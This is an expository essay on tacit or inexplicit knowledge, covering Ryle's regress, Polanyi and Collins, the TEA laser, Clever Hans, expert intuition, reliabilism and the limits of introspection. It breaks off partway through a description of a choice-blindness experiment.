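# Inexplicit knowledge: inferring and recovering what experts know but cannot state

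## What it means to know something without being able to state it

Inexplicit knowledge is knowledge that shows in what someone does or produces but that they have not put into words and may be unable to. The usual example is recognising a face. Most people can pick a friend out of a crowd, even at a bad angle and years after they last met. If asked how, they can offer only a few details, such as a long nose or a high hairline, that fit thousands of strangers equally well. They are right nearly every time, so they are responding to whatever sets this face apart, but they cannot say what it is.

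Experts show the same gap in their own fields. A doctor may see that a patient is seriously ill before she can name a sign, and a mathematician may feel sure of a theorem years before he can prove it. Philosophers and sociologists have written about such cases since the 1940s under the names know-how, tacit knowledge and implicit knowledge, which overlap in meaning but are not synonyms. They disagree over whether what these experts have is a kind of knowledge or only an ability. The phrase "cannot say" also covers several different situations.

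### Knowing how and knowing that

Most of this literature starts from a distinction that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) drew in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, between knowing that something is the case (that Ithaca is in New York State) and knowing how to do something (cook an omelette, persuade a jury). Ryle was attacking a doctrine he took to be orthodox, that an action is intelligent only because the agent also considers some proposition about how to act. He called a defender of this doctrine an intellectualist.

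His best example is a chess lesson. A strong player teaches a weak one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The weak player memorises them all but may still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others does not solve the problem, because he can misapply that one too.

The regress argument makes this general:

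1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the agent first considers a proposition about how to do it, and considers it intelligently.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something people do well or badly. The weak chess player may bring the wrong maxim to mind.
3. So, by step 1, the agent must first consider another proposition, about what to consider.
4. Considering that proposition intelligently requires yet another, and so on without end.
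5. Nobody could then ever begin to act intelligently. People plainly do, so the supposition is false.

Ryle found the same pattern in a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher offers him an extra premise, that if the original premises are true, the conclusion is true. He accepts it but still does not see that the conclusion follows. More premises will not help, because inferring a conclusion from premises is something one does, and he lacks the ability to do it.

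Ryle also disliked the word "implicit". He thought it was evasive to credit an untaught but capable reasoner with implicit knowledge of the logician's formulas, because this assumes that a proposition must lie behind every skill and doesn't explain how someone could know the proposition and still act foolishly. But he held that someone can always, in principle, explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and that logicians extract their formulas from arguments that people were already making well. On his view, then, an explicit account of a skill can be correct without being a copy of anything in the expert's head.

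Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson answered in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs the exchange, the regress needs the premise that whoever does something uses knowledge of how to do it. Stanley and Williamson accept this only for intentional actions, such as a clown tumbling on purpose, and not for a clumsy man tripping. But people often bring a fact to mind without intending to. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without setting out to contemplate it. Contemplating the fact then needs no know-how of its own, so the regress stops. Carl Ginet had gone further in 1975 and denied that using knowledge requires contemplating it at all. Someone who turns the knob and pushes the door to leave a room shows that he knows how the door opens, and he doesn't have to say anything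 to himself about doors to do it.

This works against the regress as set out above, but it is less clear that it answers what Ryle meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* takes his "knowledge-that" to mean considering recipes and instructions in order to guide action. On that reading, answering him with silent mental states that represent propositions begs the question. Brian Weatherson has also reformulated the regress so that it doesn't depend on intentional action. Remembering to check the blind spot when reversing is intelligent even if the driver never decided to remember. Bringing the right fact to bear at the right moment therefore looks like an intelligent performance itself, and the regress starts again.

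The positive argument for intellectualism comes from grammar. "Marie knows how to play the piano" has the same grammatical structure as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and Mary's knowledge is knowledge of a fact that answers the question "where?". By the same reasoning, a person knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way she herself could swim. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) argues that this seems paradoxical because people wrongly think of factual knowledge as purely contemplative, when it may be directly involved in action.

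Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and correctly tells a beginner, "that is a way in which you could swim too". The beginner believes her and so knows the relevant fact, but she still cannot swim. Stanley and Williamson reply that she must know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", meaning roughly that she must grasp the way of swimming as something to do and not only as something to watch. John Koethe suspected that this makes the definition of know-how circular. Carlotta Pavese has tried to defend the notion by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into the smallest operations that the system can already carry out.

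Stanley later tried to do without practical modes of presentation. He suggested that the beginner doesn't know that she could swim like that in her present physical state. Ephraim Glick's counterexample is a strong swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims. Shown a recording of herself, she learns that this is how she can swim in her present state, but she would still drown. *Practical Modes of Presentation* (Rusu, 2025) starts from the same gap, since knowing that you should kick the ball in a certain way is not always knowing how to score.

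The dispute between intellectualists and followers of Ryle settles less about unstated knowledge than one might expect. An intellectualist can grant that the swimmer has knowledge she cannot convey by talking, because talk does not transmit the practical mode of presentation. A follower of Ryle will say that she has an ability. On both views, an observer can ask what regularities her strokes follow. The intellectualist would take a correct answer to report what she knows, while the follower of Ryle would take it to describe what she does.

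### Polanyi and Collins on tacit knowledge

The face example comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who used it to illustrate his thesis that "we can know more than we can tell". The thesis is ambiguous. Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether it means that we cannot tell at a given moment or that we never can, and whether we cannot put any part of the knowledge into words or just cannot state all of it at once.

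Polanyi's earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) has the same ambiguity. He wrote that a skilled performer follows rules without knowing them as rules, and he called the rules "unspecifiable". *Tacit Knowledge*, a background paper from the London School of Economics, distinguishes two readings. On the weak reading, performers do not need to state the rules to use them, and may do worse if they try, as people do when they think about their arm while catching a ball. On the strong reading, nobody could state the rules at all. Polanyi's remarks on apprenticeship lean towards the strong reading. The apprentice imitates the master and picks up rules that the master himself does not know, so a craft disappears if nobody practises it for a generation. But the weak reading would explain the loss just as well, provided no observer had worked out the rules in time.

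Malik (2021), in *Tacit Knowing*, takes Polanyi to hold the strong view. The London paper suggests that he wanted both, the strong view to impress and the weak one to retreat to. His wording gives this some support, since he wrote that research can "rarely" specify such rules completely. The philosopher Jerry Fodor also raises a difficulty for the strong view. He argues that a creature can know how to do something without knowing the answer to "how does one do it?", but that there must be an answer. That answer may still be too long or too fine-grained for anyone to write down.

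In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins sorted tacit knowledge by what prevents people from stating it. Henry reviews the book in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, using examples from his own work as a doctor.

Relational tacit knowledge stays unsaid only because of how people happen to deal with each other and what they pay attention to. A doctor running late does not notice that his patient is annoyed, but the knowledge would have been explicit if he had paid attention or she had complained. Somatic tacit knowledge stays unsaid because of the limits of the human body and brain. One of Collins's examples is touch-typing, where skilled typists slow down when they consciously follow the rules they first learned. Collective tacit knowledge is what people have by taking part in a society. A flowchart for diagnosing rashes depends on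 a reader who can tell a rash from a bruise and a patient who finds the rash troubling enough to see a doctor. How troubling people find a rash varies between cultures. Collins thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that collective knowledge will always remain tacit.

The "never" in that last claim looks weaker now than it did in 2010. Henry, following Collins, doubted that anyone could build a machine to identify reliably a rash that kept changing its shape and place. Image models now learn categories of that sort from labelled photographs, and Collins counts mechanisation as one way of making something explicit. Still, nobody has written out in words all that such a flowchart takes for granted.

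Henry also observes that a doctor at work experiences all three kinds in the same way, so he cannot tell by introspection which kind he is relying on. Henry and his colleagues filmed routine visits and played the recordings back to the doctors and patients. Most of their comments were about things they had not noticed at the time, which is relational knowledge. The method favours that result, though, because an interview can only bring out what people can say once prompted.

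Thornton's main complaint is that Collins uses the word "knowledge" too loosely. In the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new design of gas laser. No scientist succeeded from written sources alone; all who succeeded had learned something from personal contact with people who had a working laser. It later emerged that one wire, the top lead, had to be short. Builders who copied an existing laser had made the lead short without knowing why. Collins calls this a case of not knowing what one knows. Thornton replies that nobody knew anything about the lead, since the builders got its length right by copying and not by being sensitive to the length itself.

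Katherine Hawley makes a similar point with an everyday example. Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. He doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't bear the way she unconsciously taps on the packet. She annoys him every time without knowing how to annoy him, so reliable success is not enough for knowledge. Recognising a face is closer to knowledge than the laser builders' copying in one respect, which an observer can check. The person's answer changes if the face changes, whereas a builder copying a laser with a long lead would have copied the long lead.

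### Wider terms: inexplicit ideas and intellectual dark matter

The physicist David Deutsch speaks of "inexplicit ideas". In *Physics of Inexplicit Ideas*, a podcast conversation with him, Tanett (2023) describes these as knowledge that is not in words. The term is broader than "tacit" as Polanyi and Collins use it, because it does not imply that the knowledge is hard to put into words, or that it is bodily or practical. Both a half-formed theory and a sense of rhythm are inexplicit in this sense.

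Samo Burja, who writes about how institutions work, has a term that covers all of these. "Intellectual dark matter" is knowledge that the public cannot see but that an observer can infer exists, because our institutions would fall apart if they had only the visible knowledge. He takes the name from astronomy, where galaxies would fly apart if they had only the mass their light suggests. The main forms of intellectual dark matter are lost, proprietary and tacit knowledge. A short summary of the idea, *Most Knowledge Is Dark Matter We Cannot Directly Observe*, gives Roman concrete as an example of lost knowledge, and the returns of the Medallion Fund, a hedge fund run by Renaissance Technologies, as evidence of proprietary knowledge.

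Whether knowledge belongs in Burja's category depends on who the observer is. The fund's managers may have written down every detail of their method, which would make it explicit to them but still dark to the public. Lost knowledge has no living holder, so observers can only study what it produced.

### Four senses of "cannot state"

Much of the confusion in these debates goes away once one asks who cannot state the knowledge, and why. There are four conditions to keep apart:

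- Unsaid: the holder could state it but has not, or not to this audience.
- Not yet sayable by this person: the holder lacks the words, the concepts or the attention, and might acquire them.
- Sayable by someone else: an observer can state what the holder relies on, whether or not the holder ever could.
- Not sayable by anyone.

The educational researcher Georg Hans Neuweg, whose work Malik draws on, calls knowledge tacit in the weak sense if only an observer can state it, and tacit in the strong sense if nobody can. It is very hard to show that knowledge is tacit in the strong sense, because however many attempts to state it have failed, a later one could succeed.

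A company's chemist can write down a trade-secret recipe, and very likely has, but the company doesn't share it. To an outsider, the secret can look just like a skill, because in both cases they see a good product and get no explanation.

An observer can state how a cyclist keeps her balance. Collins quotes a formula of Polanyi's, which says that a rider who tips to one side by an angle α must steer into a curve on that side whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*²/α, where *v* is her speed. No human rides by calculating this, but Collins remarks that a robot with faster reactions might, and concludes that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton objects that what a robot can do doesn't change what the rider knows, and that Collins has described the task instead of her knowledge of it. Thornton seems right about the rider, but the formula is still a true statement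 of something her steering conforms to. Malik finds it implausible to credit the physicist with knowledge while denying any to the cyclist whose riding he had to analyse to get it.

Native speakers reject a garbled sentence at once but mostly cannot state the rule it breaks. Linguists can state many of these rules, but it is disputed whether the speakers themselves know them. Noam Chomsky credits children with tacit knowledge of universal features of language. Thomas Nagel objects that a person knows a rule only if she could in principle recognise it as her own when shown it, and that Chomsky's universals are far too abstract for that. Malik thinks it too hasty to reject tacit knowledge in general on such grounds, because philosophers usually count acquaintance with something as knowledge, though it is not a matter of true or false belief either.

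A mathematician's hunch is the hardest case to classify. Polanyi's *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) holds that no rules can account for how an inquirer finds a good idea to start from, which would mean that no one could state the hunch. But mathematicians often find the words for a hunch later, and in those cases they had only been unable to state it until then. A finished proof does not settle whether a hunch can be stated, because it can show that the hunch was right without showing what prompted it.

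When an expert cannot explain what they know, an observer has to work from expert output, which is anything the expert produces that others can inspect, such as a diagnosis, a chess move or a theorem. Distillation means building a simpler or more explicit account that reproduces those outputs. Comparison means examining outputs together, especially ones that differ in only one respect, to find which features the expert's judgement depends on. Verification means testing an output, or an account of how the expert reached it, without relying on the expert's word.

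## Inferring unstated knowledge from good results

Before trying to recover what an expert cannot state, people need some reason to think there is anything to recover. A run of good results usually persuades them. When a nurse is repeatedly right about which infants are falling ill, or a mathematician keeps guessing theorems that other people later prove, it seems that they must know something they haven't stated. The expert's own conviction is a poor reason, because people with no skill also have strong hunches. Burja's "intellectual dark matter" applies the inference from good results to whole institutions.

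The argument has five steps:

1. The expert's results are better than chance and selection would explain.
2. What the expert can state does not account for them.
3. No outside prompt accounts for them either.
4. So the expert holds some structure that carries the information.
5. That structure is knowledge.

An observer can test the claims about chance, statements and prompts. The inference to a hidden structure works by eliminating rival explanations, so it is only as good as the list of rivals. Whether the structure counts as knowledge is a philosophical question on which people who agree on all the facts still disagree.

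### Luck and selection

Suppose that 1,024 people each predict ten tosses of a fair coin. Each has a 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) chance of getting all ten right, so on average one of them will, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Someone who meets only the winner sees a 1 in 1,024 result, though it is roughly what anyone who knew about the other 1,023 people would expect. The 1 in 1,024 figure is correct for a person picked in advance, but the winner attracted notice because of her record.

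A winner selected from a large group may still have skill. Suppose instead that the 1,024 people make yes-or-no forecasts about markets, that ten of them have real skill and are right 80% of the time, and that the rest are guessing. A skilled forecaster has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, probability of being right ten times in a row, so on average about one skilled forecaster and about one guesser will have perfect records. Someone with a perfect record therefore has a roughly even chance of being skilled.

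More forecasts would help settle whether the forecaster with the perfect record is skilled. A guesser gets at least eight of the next ten right about 5.5% of the time, and a skilled forecaster about 68% of the time. If she does this, the odds that she is skilled rise from about even to about 13 to 1. The new forecasts are such strong evidence because they played no part in selecting her.

One reader of Burja's essay asked how anyone could rule out luck or fraud, since fraud would look just like hidden knowledge. The reply was that the fund in Burja's example was about twenty years old, which mostly ruled out luck, and took money only from employees and their families, which mostly ruled out fraud. The point about fraud is reasonable, but age alone is weak evidence against luck. A fund with an even chance of beating the market each year has about one chance in a million of beating it twenty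 years running, so an observer would want to know how many of those years the fund won and how many other funds were trying.

Often nobody has counted the results. Chess players have ratings, but researchers who study firefighters or nurses usually identify the experts by asking their colleagues. Colleagues may well be right that a fire would have spread less under a different captain, but a reputation can grow out of a few memorable successes, and then it has the same selection problem as the winning coin-tosser's record.

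### Where to expect real skill

In the forecasting example, the answer depended on how many of the 1,024 people had real skill. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives a way to estimate this for a whole field. Daniel Kahneman was known for experiments on errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein for field studies of experts whose intuitions were good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

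Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition needs two things. First, the environment must have high validity, meaning that there are stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues (features of a case that a judgement may depend on) and what happens later. Second, the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. Their reasoning rests on Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition: a cue in the situation calls up information stored in memory, which supplies the answer. A person can't recognise cues that don't exist or that they have had no chance to learn, so in either case a correct hunch would be luck.

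There are probably early signs that a burning building is about to collapse or that a sick infant has an infection. Share prices are different, because if public information could predict a price, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasting also does badly. Philip Tetlock followed expert forecasters for fifteen years and found them no better than untrained newspaper readers. High validity does not require certainty, though. Poker has high validity because a skilled player's bets are better on average, even though she loses many hands.

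James Shanteau's 1992 review found real expertise among livestock judges, chess masters and mathematicians, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. An auditor may be expert with accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is normal, so a good record on one task is weak evidence of hidden knowledge about another.

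Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions develops only under conditions that can be specified. But good conditions do not guarantee skill. Baseball scouts had plenty of opportunity to learn and still gave too much weight to how a player looked. The conditions are best used to make a starting estimate of a person's skill, which that person's record then raises or lowers.

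An expert's confidence adds little evidence that they have unstated knowledge. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he could tell how each would do. He kept feeling this even after reports from the training school showed that his predictions were nearly worthless. Confidence often depends on how well the pieces of evidence fit together, so weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make an expert very confident.

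An expert can also beat chance without luck or skill, by causing the outcomes they predict. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and made his hunches come true. So the first step of the argument needs an extra condition, that the expert's judgement does not bring about the outcome that seems to confirm it. An art critic whose praise raises prices would not meet this condition. Mathematicians meet it more easily because believing a theorem doesn't make it true.

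### What the instructions left out

One can test whether an expert's statements account for her results by giving the statements to a competent person who has no other information. Laboratories copying the TEA laser unintentionally ran roughly this test in the early 1970s. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports interviews with the people involved.

The TEA laser works at atmospheric pressure, where an electric discharge through gas tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory announced a solution in 1970, and by the summer of 1971 the British laboratories had built the device or were trying to. The parts were ordinary, and most laser laboratories already had much of the equipment. Someone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. It was also easy to tell whether a copy had succeeded, because it either worked as a laser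 or did not.

Written sources were not enough for anyone Collins spoke to, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports. They also needed personal contact, which came through visits, telephone calls or people changing jobs. A first visit was often followed by a failed attempt and then more visits. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins added that nobody succeeded when the informant was only a "middle man".

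Builders copied the laser's short top lead without knowing that it mattered. The documents lacked this detail because a circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how long the wires are. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that the capacitor was big and heavy, so people working from the diagram naturally put it on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance was too high for the laser to work. Builders who had visited another laboratory made a complicated metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

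The experts also said things that were false. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely, which one laboratory could not manage. But another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well.

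All this supports the claim that what the experts had stated did not account for their success, but it is weaker evidence that they could not have stated more. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that you have done something but never enough to let anyone else do it. Laboratories competed for credit and grants, and some answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Knowledge withheld in this way could have been stated. But secrecy cannot explain all the failures. Collins replies that attempts also failed after close inspection of a working laser in an open atmosphere, because the source laboratories did not understand their own machines. One builder had four mutually contradictory theories of how his laser worked.

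A later article put more in writing than the early papers had, including scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. One American laboratory set out to follow it, but first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were right. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a similar mixture of causes. Western groups tried for some years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, and succeeded only in 1999, about twenty years after the originals. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

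What an expert can state also changes over time. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not describe how they did it. The researchers then questioned them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Before those interviews, an observer could properly have inferred from the nurses' good results that they had unstated knowledge, but not that nobody would ever state it.

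### Clever Hans and the outside prompt

An expert may also get the answer from someone else without either of them noticing. The standard example is Hans, a horse in Berlin who in 1904 appeared able to do arithmetic, read, name musical notes and tell the day of the week of a given date. He gave most of his answers by tapping a hoof. His owner, von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to think. Hans sometimes answered other people too, which seemed to rule out a trick by von Osten.

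In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. He alternated the two kinds so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or confused horse. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. In another test, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number to Hans without telling the other, then asked him for the sum. He was right 3 times out of 31, compared with 29 out of 31 when both men knew the sum.

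In the blind trials, Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates that the questioner had not worked out. He got these right because his keeper happened to be standing there and knew those four answers. When Pfungst moved to more distant dates, which the keeper could not work out either, Hans failed.

Pfungst then looked for how the questioner was prompting Hans. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 6% of the trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner and in 89% of those in which he could. The prompt was therefore visual, and Pfungst found it by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upwards, and Hans stopped. These movements were involuntary, and onlookers who did not know what to look for never saw them. Pfungst confirmed the explanation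 by controlling the movements himself. He could make Hans fail by suppressing them and make him stop at any number by producing them on purpose.

Hans's results were far better than chance, and he could not say how he got them. He had learned the remarkable skill of reading head movements that people missed, but the questioner was doing the arithmetic.

Human experts pick up answers from other people too. A radiologist may know that a worried colleague ordered the scan. The neonatal nurses were right about infections before the blood tests came back, but if someone had already sent a sample, someone suspected an infection. An observer could check for this by asking nurses to judge infants without telling them which ones the doctors were testing.

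Such a test is reliable only if the blinding works. An earlier set of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans was right in 72% of those trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans saw nothing. On that count, Hans appeared to be right about half the time without seeing anyone, which suggested that he needed no visual prompt.

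### From good results to a hidden structure

Once an observer has excluded luck, selection, self-fulfilling judgements, stated rules and outside prompts, something about the expert must make her answers match the facts. Picking the right one of 1,024 equally likely answers takes ten bits of information, or ten yes-or-no distinctions. She gets some of that information from the case in front of her. But a novice looking at the same infant cannot tell that it is ill, so the expert must also have some way of getting from what she sees to the right answer, which is all that "structure" means in this argument.

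The structure behind an expert's good results may be a very large collection of remembered cases rather than a rule. Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master can immediately recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, so there may be no single principle behind the master's moves for an observer to find. Kahneman and Klein argue that it must be possible in principle to specify the valid cues, even if the expert does not know what they are. That seems right, but it leaves open how the expert combines the cues, and quite different hidden structures can give the same results.

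The structure may also be outside the expert. The argument by elimination also applies to the builders who copied the short top lead, because their success was not luck, they could not explain it, and nobody was prompting them. But the information about the lead was in the apparatus, which strengthens Thornton's objection in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*.

An observer can separate the two by taking the expert away from her usual equipment and colleagues. One of the Canadian physicists came close to passing such a test. He saw that the success of a laser that another laboratory had built depended on the transformer's inductance, which people at the time thought insignificant. He told Collins that only his previous experience had let him see this. He had identified the feature that mattered on a machine that was not his own, which the copyists had not shown they could do.

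### Whether it counts as knowledge

The last step of the argument conflates whether the nurse knows that this infant has an infection with whether she knows the thing she relies on, for instance that certain cues go with infection. The second question is much like the dispute over whether speakers know the rules of their grammar. Epistemologists have mostly argued about the first, and their usual example is an imagined chicken-sexer who sorts newly hatched chicks by sex almost without error but has no idea how she does it. (Chicken-sexing is a real trade, and psychologists have run an experiment on it, but the philosophers' example is simplified.) The question is whether the imagined sexer knows that a chick is male when she picks it up and says "male".

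On the traditional view, which goes back to Plato, knowledge is justified true belief. The sexer's belief is true, but she cannot justify it. Reliabilists say that she knows anyway. In the simplest form of their view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* defines it, a person knows something if and only if she believes it, it is true, and a reliable process formed the belief. A process is reliable if it produces mostly true beliefs. The sexer's process does, whether or not she can describe it.

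Internalists object that this leaves out the believer's own point of view. In 1980 Laurence BonJour gave the example of Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects but has no evidence for or against clairvoyance in general or his own power. One day the power causes him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, though he has no other evidence of where the President is. BonJour thinks the belief is irrational and that Norman therefore does not know it. BonJour also described Samantha, another clairvoyant, who holds the same belief despite good evidence that the President is somewhere else. A reliabilist can deal with Samantha by adding that people must not ignore evidence against their beliefs, but this does not help with Norman, who has no such evidence to ignore.

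Keith Lehrer's Mr. Truetemp example removes the paranormal element. A surgeon has secretly implanted a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of the result. Truetemp finds himself thinking, correctly, that it is 104 degrees. He accepts the thought without reflection and never checks a thermometer. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp surely does not know that it is 104 degrees.

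Most people are inclined to accept that verdict, including Alvin Goldman, who developed reliabilism. Goldman explains this inclination away by proposing that people judge such cases by comparing them with familiar examples of good and bad thinking, such as clear eyesight or wishful thinking, and that Truetemp's implant matches none of the good ones. Jennifer Nagel, in *Knowledge and Reliability* (2012), finds this explanation incomplete. If a case matches neither the good examples nor the bad ones, people should have no clear reaction to it, yet they react negatively to Truetemp's.

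Nagel's own defence is that Truetemp, as readers naturally picture him, is not reliable. A thought about the temperature comes to him, and then he accepts it. People who stop to consider an odd thought normally weigh the reasons they are aware of, and that kind of thinking is reliable only if they have some. Truetemp has none and accepts the thought anyway. His temperature beliefs all turn out true, but reliability is a tendency to reach the truth, and someone can have a string of successes without it, as the winning coin-tosser does. An internalist can reply that the implant also causes the acceptance, so the whole process is reliable after all. Nagel grants that readers can, with effort, understand the story this way, but she doubts that their intuitions about such an unfamiliar mind are worth much.

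Other critics challenge BonJour's assumptions. Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, argues that BonJour wrongly treats a person's subjective perspective as easy to separate from her psychological processes. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, thinks BonJour relies on a highly questionable idea of what it means to be rational and responsible.

This dispute matters much less for real experts. Unlike Norman and Truetemp, who have never checked whether they are right, a nurse or chess master acquired her skill by repeatedly finding out whether she was right. Kahneman and Klein treat that feedback as necessary for such skill. Her record can therefore give her good reason to trust her judgement, even if she cannot name a single cue, and an internalist can accept that as a justification. The hard cases are people who are reliable but have never learned how their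 judgements turned out, or who remember only their successes.

In *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, Robert Brandom accepts that someone can know a thing she cannot justify, but he asks what other people are doing when they call her reliable. If a hatchery manager's records show that a chick sexer is right 98 times in 100, then when she says "male", the manager can reason that the chick is male because she is nearly always right about such chicks. The manager can state this justification, though the sexer has none herself. For Brandom, calling her reliable means endorsing this kind of inference, from her believing something to its being so. He thinks reliabilists are wrong to conclude that a theory of knowledge could do without reasons, since the observer may have them even when the knower does not.

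Brandom also holds that reliability is always relative to a class of cases, as Hans illustrates. When the questioner had seen the card, Hans was right 98% of the time, so an onlooker could have learned the number by counting his taps. When nobody had seen it, his taps were nearly useless. Both assessments of his reliability are correct, and Brandom concludes that objective probabilities alone give no stable answer to whether a belief is knowledge. Zalabardo (2017) disagrees in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, arguing that the problem does not undermine an account on which a belief must track the truth to count as knowledge, provided that the account defines tracking by conditional probabilities, such as how likely someone is to hold the belief if it is true.

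Many people may also share the checking. De Brasi (2015), in *Reliability and Social Knowledge-Relevant Responsibility*, thinks knowledge needs both reliability and responsibility, and he looks for the responsibility in how communities divide intellectual work over time. On such a view, an unreflective expert could know things partly because other people had tested judgements like hers.

### That something is known, what it is, and who may rely on it

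People who say that an expert knows more than she can tell may be claiming that she has knowledge she can't state, that they know what it is, or that someone is entitled to act on it. These claims need different evidence. If the expert's good results hold up when tested for luck, selection and prompting, they are good evidence for the first claim, even if the observer has no idea what she knows.

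Von Osten's example shows how easily people move from the first claim to the second. He was right that Hans was responding to something, but he thought Hans could hear questions that the questioner only thought. When he tested this, 95% of the answers were wrong in 20 trials where he believed he had blocked the horse's hearing, and every answer was right in 28 trials where he believed the sound could get through. When Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans gave some correct answers with his hearing supposedly blocked, and did just as well when Pfungst had not even silently asked the question. Von Osten's expectations had apparently affected his own movements, so his test confirmed whatever he already believed.

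People can be justified in relying on an expert's judgment before anyone can say what she knows, but only in the kinds of cases where she has a good track record. The hatchery manager may sell the chicks on the sexer's word though neither of them knows what she is responding to. Likewise, the neonatal unit had reason to act on its nurses' alarms before anyone had listed the cues. An adult ward that hired one of those nurses would not have the same reason to rely on her, and a few of the cues she had learned would mislead her because they are the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

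## Why asking the expert is not enough

The neonatal nurses could not at first say how they spotted infections, but they told researchers a good deal once asked about particular infants. Asking experts how they do things is therefore worthwhile, but they leave things out and sometimes give reasons that had nothing to do with their judgement. An omission often shows up when a novice follows the expert's account and gets stuck. A false reason is harder to catch because it usually sounds sensible.

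### Reasons that did not move the person

The best-known evidence that people give false reasons for their choices is a mock consumer survey described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In the survey, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality, and explained their choice. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may look along a row from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen everything.

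In another experiment, 81 male students memorised pairs of words. Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made students more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20% on average. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked whether the words had affected them, about a third agreed that they probably had. But for some answers, many more students said they had been influenced than could have been.

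People also credit causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how strongly the extract affected students, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so reading the description gave people no better idea of its effect on them than guessing would have.

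Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain a judgement usually infer a plausible cause rather than observe the real one. Their explanations are often right, because the real cause is often the plausible one. A doctor who says she suspected an infection because of the patient's fever may be correct, but on this view she might have said the same if something else had alarmed her.

The experiments have weaknesses, most of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also objects that sceptics confuse the process of deciding, which a person may be able to introspect, with the psychological causes of that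 process. This distinction may defend introspection, but it does little to help someone recover an expert's knowledge, because they need to know which features of the case produced the judgement.

The stocking experiment also can't identify any particular shopper whose reason was false. Position clearly affected the group, but about a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the right-most pair even if position made no difference. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one he or she found more attractive. The experimenter then slid the photograph across the table and sometimes asked why the participant had chosen it. In 3 of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead,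 and asked the participant to explain choosing it.

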